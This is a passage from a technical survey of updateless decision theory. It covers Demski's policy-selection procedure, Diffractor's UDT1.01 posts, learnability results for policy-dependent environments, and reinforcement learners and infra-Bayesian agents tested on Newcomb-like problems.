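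In Agent Simulates Predictor, another of his problems, the agent has to choose its policy before the predictor finishes reasoning. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor runs an inductor for g(n) stages, fewer than the agent's n. By the time it acts, the agent can repeat the predictor's calculation and work out what is in the opaque box. An agent that waits until then to decide takes both boxes, and a predictor that has learned to expect this leaves the opaque box empty. But if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can work out which policy the agent has chosen, so the agent does best with a policy of one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5% of the time.

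Demski also describes a builder who examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. The procedure can lead the agent to plant them, provided the agent picks its policy before learning that it exists. If the builder gives the agent facts about itself or sensory data at the start, the agent may already know too much for this to work.

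The right stopping time therefore depends on the problem, and Demski gives no general way to find it. His results describe only what the agent's choices converge to as n grows. He called the procedure a "dirty trick" that provides no insight, though he thought it cleanly solved more problems than any other trick he knew.

He expects the procedure to fail on one problem, Troll Bridge, whatever f is. Staying put is worth 5 and crossing the bridge is worth 10, but if the agent crosses while exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and crossing is worth 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then cross only when exploring, so crossing really would lead to 0. The agent can follow this argument too, so it can prove that if "crossing leads to 0" is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.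 A slower f delays this proof but doesn't prevent it, so the agent eventually concludes that crossing leads to 0 and crosses only when exploring.

Demski hadn't checked this argument in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments and suggested considering a trader that starts with 90% of the market's money and wants to cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to certainty as soon as a proof arrives, this trader would immediately lose its money. He conceded that the argument might fail for an inductor whose prices move more gradually.

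### Could an earlier state choose the stopping time?

Christiano also asked how the procedure differed from UDT2, a proposal in which the agent chooses among programs and decides how long to think before choosing. Demski answered that he could define his own version precisely, whereas nobody had done so for UDT2. His agent is also only mostly updateless, and f sets the degree. He didn't expect his version to solve any problem that UDT2 would get wrong.

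Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for muggings at the start and immediately decide how to respond. Demski objected that a logical inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging. Armstrong also proposed that the agent commit to ignoring the result of the coin. Demski accepted this as a special case, but thought an agent would usually want to decide how to respond to information rather than sort it into facts to use and facts to ignore.

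Richard Ngo suggested adding another level, so that an even earlier state of the inductor decides how to use the early state. On the millionth problem, a state that had run for about four stages would then decide how to use one that had run for 20. Martín Soto replied that extra levels give more protection against learning too much, but leave more of the decision to a very early state that may choose badly. He thought the problem had no general solution, because an agent can know which information to avoid only if it has already thought hard about that information, and so has updated, or if it started with a lucky prior.

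Soto's argument rules out a stopping rule that works in every problem, but not one that works in most of the problems an agent will meet. Demski wanted such a rule to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about, because mistakes in either direction are harmful. An agent that ignores too much of what it learns may give up control to beings that people don't think exist. If it ignores too little, it may miss chances to cooperate with others who reason the same way.

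### When two agents both want to decide first

Demski later argued, in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), that policy selection doesn't solve coordination between different agents. For example, in the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose both get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash, and that if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. A driver who knows that the other is committed to going straight should swerve, since −1 is better than −10. An updateless agent can exploit an opponent who reasons this way by committing first. But two updateless agents may both commit to going straight and crash.

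Each agent wants to decide before the other, and also wants to know how the other's behaviour depends on its own. Choosing a policy for dealing with the other agent is harder than choosing an action, and an agent has to do it with less thought if it is to decide first. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

Two separate agents may start from different priors, unlike a single agent's other selves, which share its prior. Demski points out that people's starting assumptions agree in practice largely because they have long experience of the same world. If they set that experience aside, they have no reason to expect their remaining assumptions to match. He raises the same objection to moral theories that ask everyone to choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society, because someone behind one veil can't tell which veil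 the others are behind.

More computing power doesn't necessarily help. One commenter imagined playing chicken against an updateless agent that can simulate the human driver's decision. The commenter would go straight, expecting the agent to foresee this and swerve. To avoid being exploited, the agent might have to refuse to treat its proof of what the other driver will do as a fixed fact, and nobody knows how to do this in general. Another commenter argued that no player can be best in every such game, because the best strategy depends on who else is playing.

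Demski still thought agents should be updateless about facts they observe. He was less sure about facts they work out by reasoning, although he disliked treating the two so differently. He tentatively suggested that agents might learn to be updateless, instead of relying on a fixed prior to make them so.

### Observations that the table doesn't list

Diffractor's *UDT1.01* series also treats updatelessness as something an agent has to learn. He defines an observation as any information that affects what the agent does, including the results of its own calculations. Only some observations are plannable, meaning that the agent could write down a response to them in advance, and the rest are unplanned.

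In the policies discussed so far, what the agent sees is plannable. To choose among those policies, though, the agent may have to estimate the chance of rain, or how much it benefits from being someone who keeps secrets. Different estimates would lead it to choose different actions, so the estimates are observations too, but the policy has no entries for them. In Demski's procedure, the inductor's beliefs when the agent chooses its policy are unplanned observations. If the agent freezes its policy at that point, what it later sees in the world is plannable.

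The agent could also try to plan for the results of its calculations. If each observation in the three-step problem with 128 policies came with the answer to one yes-or-no calculation, there would be more than two million policies. To compare them, the agent would need to calculate further things, such as how its response to one estimate affects situations in which it has a different estimate. It would not have planned for the results of those calculations, so there are always some observations for which it has no planned response.

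An agent also has a good reason to leave some choices until later. Suppose option A is equally likely to be worth $30 or nothing, option B is worth $12, and a calculation will reveal the value of A. Committing to A now is worth $15 on average. Waiting is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 12 = $21, because the agent can choose B if A is worthless. In general, choosing after learning something is worth at least as much on average as choosing beforehand, provided that nothing responds to the delay and the agent understands what it has learned. A table could match the $21 by listing a response to each result of the calculation, but only if the agent foresaw the calculation.

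So Diffractor's minimum standard is that, in any plannable situation, an agent shouldn't do worse than it would by committing to an action that depends only on plannable information. The agent doesn't have to find the best possible way of using its unplanned observations, but if it meets the standard, it has no reason to wish it were less able to think. In Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, the agent could commit to paying once it reaches town. If it would use its greater knowledge in town to refuse, and the driver foresees this, it does worse than if it ignored that knowledge.

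This standard is weaker than UDT1.1 because it applies to commitments in one situation at a time. An agent stuck at a local optimum, such as always choosing A in the labelled $100 and $200 game, still meets it.

### When deferring the decision is safe

For each action A, let now(A) be the expected utility of committing to A now, and let later(A) be the estimate the agent will have of A's expected utility if it waits. Diffractor's condition for deferring a decision is

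now(A) ≤ the agent's present expectation of later(A)

If this is true of every action, then

the highest now(A) ≤ the highest expected later(A) ≤ the expected value of the highest later(A)

The first inequality follows from the condition. The second holds because choosing after seeing all the estimates is at least as good, by those estimates, as always taking the same action. An agent that trusts its later estimates therefore expects to do at least as well by waiting. Diffractor thinks one can show, under some assumptions, that logical inductors converge to this conclusion. He calls the condition the most dubious of those assumptions and gives two cases in which it fails.

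The condition can fail if an opponent sees the agent's present commitments but can't predict its later choices. Suppose the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is a poor judge of character but can read a contract. If the agent signs a contract to pay in town, it gets a lift and gains $990,000. If it puts off the decision, the driver leaves it in the desert even if it would have paid, so its later estimate of the gain from paying will be zero.

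Predictably bad later estimates can also break the condition. Suppose a patient values an injection at $50 today but knows that fear will make them value it at −$20 once they are in the clinic. They should commit to the injection now. The condition fails here, as it should, because the later estimate is too low. But it can still hold when later estimates are too high. A gambler who expects to overvalue a bad bet can satisfy the condition for every action and still be better off committing not to bet. The agent therefore also has to believe that its later self won't overestimate bad options.

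When an agent can't settle everything in advance, it also needs to know whose estimates to use. Its earlier and later selves may disagree about how an action affects other branches. Diffractor's answer is to use a different self's beliefs for each kind of effect:

- For effects on the future, the agent uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on its own past, it uses the beliefs of the past self that its present choice affects.
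- For effects on other branches, it uses the beliefs of its latest self that didn't yet know which branch it was in.

In the mugging with the digit of π, the relevant self for evaluating the $100 is the last one that hadn't worked out the digit. An earlier self would have known less, and a later one would dismiss the $100 as impossible. This improves on Demski's f(n), which applies a single stopping time to the whole decision, because the agent can treat the digit as unknown and still use everything it has since learned about, say, what the $10 could buy.

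These earlier estimates count as reasons, so stronger reasons can outweigh them. Diffractor says that a promise made with one life at stake might not bind an agent that later finds it could save the world by breaking the promise. If the agent could save the world and also keep the promise by giving up a little more, it would do both.

### Asking the earlier self

To use an earlier self's beliefs about a situation, the agent needs a way to find out what they were. A table of all those beliefs would be too long to write down. In *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, Diffractor proposes storing an algorithm that can compute them when needed. When the agent reaches situation h, it uses the algorithm to find how much the earlier self would have expected taking action A there to help overall. The algorithm can work this out even if the earlier self never considered h.

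A standard logical inductor can't do this. Its traders may base a bet about one statement on the price of any other, so it has to find all the prices together. At each stage, it covers only a limited number of statements. It also has to keep each trader from spending more money than it has, which is difficult if there are exponentially many possible questions.

Diffractor's alternative sorts mathematical statements by length. Traders start with the shortest statements and work up to longer ones. When they bet on a statement, they can look only at prices from the same day or earlier, and only for statements no longer than that one. They can save unspent money for statements of the same length the next day, or move it to the next length up. Each price therefore depends on finitely many others, and no trader can overspend. The agent can later calculate what an early inductor's price for a long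 statement would have been, without calculating the prices of all longer statements.

Such an algorithm might also let the agent do the extra thinking it was supposed to avoid, because longer questions take longer to answer. Diffractor proposes limiting the time for each answer to a fixed multiple of the question's length. "The trillionth digit of π" is so short that the agent runs out of time before it can calculate the digit, so it is still uncertain and pays Omega. If Omega bets on whether 206,892,346 is even, the agent can tell as soon as it reads the number, and it refuses to pay. It would also refuse if Omega specified the billionth digit of π by counting to a billion in ones, because the agent could calculate the digit during the months this took.

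This partly settles when to stop thinking. The agent sets aside the results of long calculations but keeps anything it can work out about as quickly as it can understand the question.

A commenter objected that the difficulty of the calculation is irrelevant, and that what matters is whether Omega had already calculated the digit and whether it really would have paid. The objection is right about an Omega that knew the digit before making the offer, since it risked nothing. But an honest Omega could choose an easy digit without having calculated it. The agent would then still need to decide whether to use its own knowledge of the digit, and Diffractor's time limit is a rule for that decision.

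### What has appeared of UDT1.01

In *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, the first post of the series, Diffractor wrote that he "didn't quite succeed" in turning UDT into an algorithm with provable properties, but that he could see its basic outline. The series stops at its fifth post, so it doesn't include the algorithm he promised for the eighth.

The third post describes the main result without proving it. Diffractor says that in any plannable situation, whatever the agent currently does there, switching to UDT1.01 a small fraction of the time is at least as good, by the agent's own estimates, as switching to any other algorithm for the same fraction. He called the assumptions "concerningly strong" and promised to discuss them later. The published posts contain neither that discussion nor the full algorithm, so readers can't yet check the result. The result also concerns small changes in one situation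 at a time, so as described, it doesn't rule out the local optima that can trap UDT1.0.

Diffractor also failed to make a logical inductor work with UDT1.01. The hotel construction solves the problem of betting on unlimited numbers of statements, but he reports getting lost in other technical difficulties. In the fifth post, he encouraged someone else to continue the work and thought they would probably get further than he had.

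## What an agent can learn about behaviour it does not display

Every procedure described so far relies on some account of how the environment responds to the agent's policy. Kosoy and Appel admit that their treatment of the standard problems is in a sense cheating, because they assume the agent already has the right hypothesis. They are more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior could learn the rules by facing the same problem many times.

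An agent observes only the results of the policy it follows. Suppose an agent plays counterfactual mugging every day, always refuses to pay on tails, and gets nothing on heads. Its records are equally consistent with an Omega that rewards only payers and one that never rewards anyone. To tell the two apart, the agent has to start paying on tails and see what happens on heads, where it has no decision to make. It can learn how its behaviour in one branch affects another only if it varies that behaviour and attributes the change in its winnings to the right cause.

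### Regret and learnability

Learning theorists measure how well an agent does by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best policy for the environment it is in:

regret of π in e = the highest expected utility of any policy in e − the expected utility of π in e

Regret is the best policy's payoff minus the agent's payoff. In a policy-dependent environment, both payoffs depend on how the predictor responds to the policy. An agent that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and gets $1,000 therefore has a regret of $999,000, even though it took all the money in the boxes.

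For an agent that plays forever, Kosoy and Appel weight the reward in round n by (1 − γ) × γ^n, counting rounds from zero. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the closer it is to 1, the more the agent cares about the distant future. The first 100 rounds carry 63% of the total weight if γ is 0.99, but only 1% if γ is 0.9999. A patient enough agent can therefore spend 100 rounds on experiments and lose very little total reward.

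A class of environments is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret goes to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. For each γ, a single policy has to do well in every environment, because the agent does not know in advance which one it faces.

Some classes of environments aren't learnable. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it, one leading to a reward in every round and the other to nothing. If the class includes both ways of placing the reward, no policy can do well in both, however patient the agent is. A predictor can create the same problem by forecasting the agent's first choice and permanently basing its treatment of the agent on that forecast. The agent may later work out what happened, but by then it can't change the forecast.

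Kosoy and Appel carry these definitions over to infra-Bayesianism by replacing expected utility with the worst case that a hypothesis allows. They prove that if a collection of hypotheses is learnable, an agent will learn it by following the best policy for any prior that gives each hypothesis some weight. But the agent has to choose that policy from all possible policies before the first round. The policy already contains what we would call the agent's learning, in entries such as "if one-boxing has paid better for 50 rounds, keep one-boxing". So the theorem doesn't give the agent a way to learn without choosing a whole policy.

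### How far ahead a predictor may look

These results also require the continuity condition mentioned earlier, which limits how much changes to the policy in the distant future can affect the present. Kosoy and Appel define the distance between two policies as γ^t, where t is the first time they differ. Policies that agree for a long time are therefore close, and the condition requires close policies to have similar sets of possible outcomes. For a set of policy-dependent environments, this means that for any tolerance there is a number n such that, if two policies agree for the first n steps, their present effects on every environment in the set differ by no more than that tolerance.

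In repeated Newcomb's problem, the condition therefore allows an Omega that fills the box only if the agent one-boxes in the current round and the next 99, but not an Omega that requires one-boxing forever. If an agent facing the first Omega two-boxes once, in round 1,000,000, it finds the box empty only from round 999,901 to round 1,000,000.

Omega may still read the whole policy, as long as the distant future has little effect on its decision. For example, it could fill the box with a probability that starts at zero and goes up by 1/2 if the agent will one-box in this round, by 1/4 if it will one-box in the next, by 1/8 in the one after, and so on. All the rounds after the twentieth together then change the probability by less than one in a million.

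Without the condition, there may be no best policy to learn. Suppose Omega fills every box if the agent will burn $1,000 at some point, and leaves every box empty otherwise. An agent that discounts the future would do better to burn the money a day later, whatever date it picks, but if it puts off the burning forever, it gets no full boxes.

The two Omegas also differ in how much the agent loses by experimenting. If Omega looks 100 rounds ahead, the agent loses 100 full boxes by two-boxing once, which hardly matters to a patient agent. If Omega requires one-boxing forever, the agent loses every full box it would ever have received.

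Kosoy and Appel say the condition means that an agent should be able to figure out a policy-dependent environment by making bounded precommitments. Against the Omega that looks 100 rounds ahead, the agent only has to commit to its behaviour for the next 100 rounds, adding one more round each time it plays. This limits how far ahead the policy must reach, but the policy may still have to cover more than 10^30 decision points if each round has two possible observations. The agent therefore still needs some restriction on how the environment responds to different parts of its policy.

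### What trial and error teaches

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how ordinary learning algorithms behave when they face predictors. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The usual model is a Markov decision process, where the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Bell and colleagues let the next state and reward also depend on the agent's policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it chooses its actions.

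A value-based learner keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the future reward it can expect from each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent one-boxes with probability p. The opaque box is worth 10 and is full with probability p, and the other box is always worth 5. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

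p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

Always one-boxing is the best policy and earns 10. But an agent that nearly always one-boxes gets about 15 whenever it tries two-boxing, so its estimate for two-boxing rises and it starts two-boxing more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, but this lowers both estimates equally, so two-boxing still looks better by 5. The agent ends up always two-boxing and earning 5.

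Philosophers call a policy ratifiable if every action it may take is the best one available given that the agent has that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. They assume that the learner's estimates become accurate if its policy settles, and that in the long run it almost always takes the action it rates highest. Q-learning and two similar algorithms meet the first assumption if they never stop exploring, they use suitable learning rates, and the environment responds continuously to the agent's action probabilities.

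A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, that the actions it still takes are all equally good. It could keep one-boxing because it has never found out what two-boxing would pay. Even this weaker condition can rule out the best policy. In another of their examples, the agent takes the first of two actions with probability p. Both actions carry a penalty of 100 × (p − 1/2)², and the first also gives a reward of 1. The best value of p is 0.505, which is worth about 0.5. But the first action is always better by 1, so the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which is worth −24.

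Ratifiability is a different test from Taylor's local optimality, which every optimal policy passes. Taylor's agent allows for the possibility that it is the predictor's copy. A value-based learner treats the prediction as fixed while it compares actions, so it can reject an optimal policy. Newcomb's problem has only one decision and no unrealised branch, and a UDT1.0 agent would one-box. The learner therefore goes wrong by ignoring the effect of its present choice on the prediction, not by neglecting the rest of its policy.

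### Learners that never settle

Every environment that responds continuously to the agent's probabilities has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city where he predicts the agent will be. Avoiding him is worth 10 and meeting him is worth 0. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. A learner that takes its top-rated action except for rare experiments can't settle on this policy. It may switch between the cities over time, but at any moment it is nearly certain to choose one particular city, and Death is nearly certain to be there.

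A "softmax" learner does better, because it takes actions with higher estimates more often but doesn't always take the one with the highest. Bell and colleagues tested one in a version of the problem where an agent that meets Death in Aleppo gets 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. They reduced the randomness of the learner's choices over time and tried various rates of reduction. Most rates were tested with 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds, and some with 510,000 runs. The learner reliably found the right mixture when the randomness fell slowly enough.

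Reducing exploration slowly does not always make a learner converge. In one three-action problem, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, but a softmax learner's updates push it away when it gets near that policy. It can be proved that such a learner almost surely never converges.

They suspect but have not proved that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the agent. Five plotted runs support the conjecture for softmax learners. In five more, a learner with a fixed 1% exploration rate drifts from move to move in longer and longer cycles. The agent could guarantee a draw by always playing rock, but that policy isn't ratifiable because paper would then win. Mixing the three moves evenly is ratifiable, although it loses 3 per round on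 average.

### Trying an action and trying a policy

The learner fails in Newcomb's problem because of what its experiments measure. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style it chose, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving prevents accidents and looks like the better choice. But once people know that these cars are always careful, they cut in front of them, and journeys take much longer. The daily experiment doesn't measure this effect, because a car that chooses at random has no reputation for careful driving.

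An agent that normally one-boxes but occasionally tries two-boxing learns what two-boxing earns when the predictor still expects one-boxing. To learn what a policy of two-boxing earns, the agent has to adopt the policy and give the predictor time to respond. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that assign values directly to policies. These learners usually end up with the best policy among those they consider.

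Such a learner could also discover the effects of behaviour it never displays, because the payoff reflects the whole policy. In a repeated version of the three-step combination lock, it could try each of the 128 policies in turn. If every attempt is a fresh start and the lock stays the same, a sufficiently patient agent loses almost nothing this way. With ten steps there are 2^1023 policies, and it would never finish. Bell and colleagues mention that an agent might learn a function that predicts the value of any policy, so that it could use results from a few policies to learn about the rest. They say it remains to be seen how practical this is.

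Exploring actions can even create a situation that the agent's policy would otherwise rule out, and what the agent learns there can lead it to keep a worse policy. In a constructed version of transparent Newcomb, the first box holds either $100 or nothing, the second holds $1, and the predictor fills the first box with the same probability that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. An agent that two-boxes when the first box is full, except for a 1% chance of one-boxing as an experiment, finds that box full in 1% of rounds. It correctly learns from those rounds that taking both boxes pays $101 and taking one pays $100. It therefore keeps two-boxing and averages about $2 a round, when it could have averaged about $100 with a policy of one-boxing whenever the first box is full.

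### Low regret with a perfect predictor

An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid some of these mistakes if its hypotheses already include a predictor. According to *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, such an agent can achieve low regret in repeated problems only if it eventually one-boxes in the original Newcomb's problem and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail.

In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, the agent may never get the chance to contradict a false prediction. It can achieve low regret with either response to a full box, and it learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy is. Regret here is relative to the worst case the model allows, so the agent may have no regret and still collect $1,000 a round from a predictor that would have given it $1 million.

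Suppose the predictor mistakenly fills the box 1% of the time when it expects two-boxing, and losses range from 0 for the best payoff to 1 for the worst. Over a single round, "one-box if full, two-box if empty" and "always two-box" both have a worst-case expected loss of about 0.99. Over 100 rounds, the worst-case average is still 0.99 for always two-boxing, but it falls to about 0.37 for the other policy, and over 10,000 rounds to about 0.004. An agent that judges policies by worst-case expected loss therefore has a clear reason to choose the better one only if it expects many rounds.

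### An implemented infra-Bayesian learner

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, the 2026 paper whose Newcomb test was discussed earlier, describes a working agent of this kind. The agent has a grid of candidate policies and a set of measures, with constants for the branches it is no longer on. In each round, it calculates every policy's worst-case expected reward, picks the policy with the highest, draws an action from it, and updates on the result. The program passes both the action and the policy to the environment, so a simulated predictor can read the policy.

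Most of the tests use two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options, or arms, with uncertain rewards. When the researchers gave the agent a single measure, so it had no worst case to choose, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian in all four bandits they tried.

In the next test, the chance of a reward varied unpredictably between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, but the paper acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with that arm even if the first kept giving more rewards. The paper defends this by arguing that an adversary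 might be controlling the rewards, but it also says the test shows no meaningful learning.

The Newcomb test doesn't show learning either, because the researchers gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The paper reports that the same method gives optimal results in Death in Damascus, a version of it with a better payoff in Aleppo, and a coordination game. Bell and colleagues analysed these problems for learners that had to learn the payoffs, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

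Only the last experiment tests learning when the agent has no probabilities for some of the possibilities. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to the world's being risky, whereas each Bayesian agent starts with a definite estimate. The results for agents that always take the action they currently rate highest were:

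| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian agent with the right prior and did far better than one with the wrong prior. Exploring by Thompson sampling, which means acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from current beliefs, barely helped the agent with the wrong prior, and its catastrophe rate was still 64.5%.

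In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 99 times that of the Bayesian. The two arms differ by 0.4 per pull in a safe world, so a regret of 39.6 equals pulling the worse arm 99 times. Because the agent stayed away from the better arm, it did not find out that the arm was safe. According to the paper, the agent's regret bounds remain linear, meaning they grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They therefore don't guarantee that its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, as learnability requires.

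None of these tasks, and none of the experiments by Bell and colleagues, rewards behaviour in an unrealised or unreachable branch. The agent makes one choice, the same every round, and sees nothing beforehand that could call for a different response, so its policy for a round is a probability for each action. The 2026 implementation handles only these stateless problems, with finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses, although the researchers say work on decisions with several steps is under way.

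A repeated version of the closed-box mugging would be a small way to test what these experiments leave out. The agent would see heads or tails, and its response to each would affect the value of its response to the other. Experimenters could withhold Omega's rules and check whether the agent learns to pay on tails and open the box on heads, or settles for refusing on tails and taking the $60 on heads.
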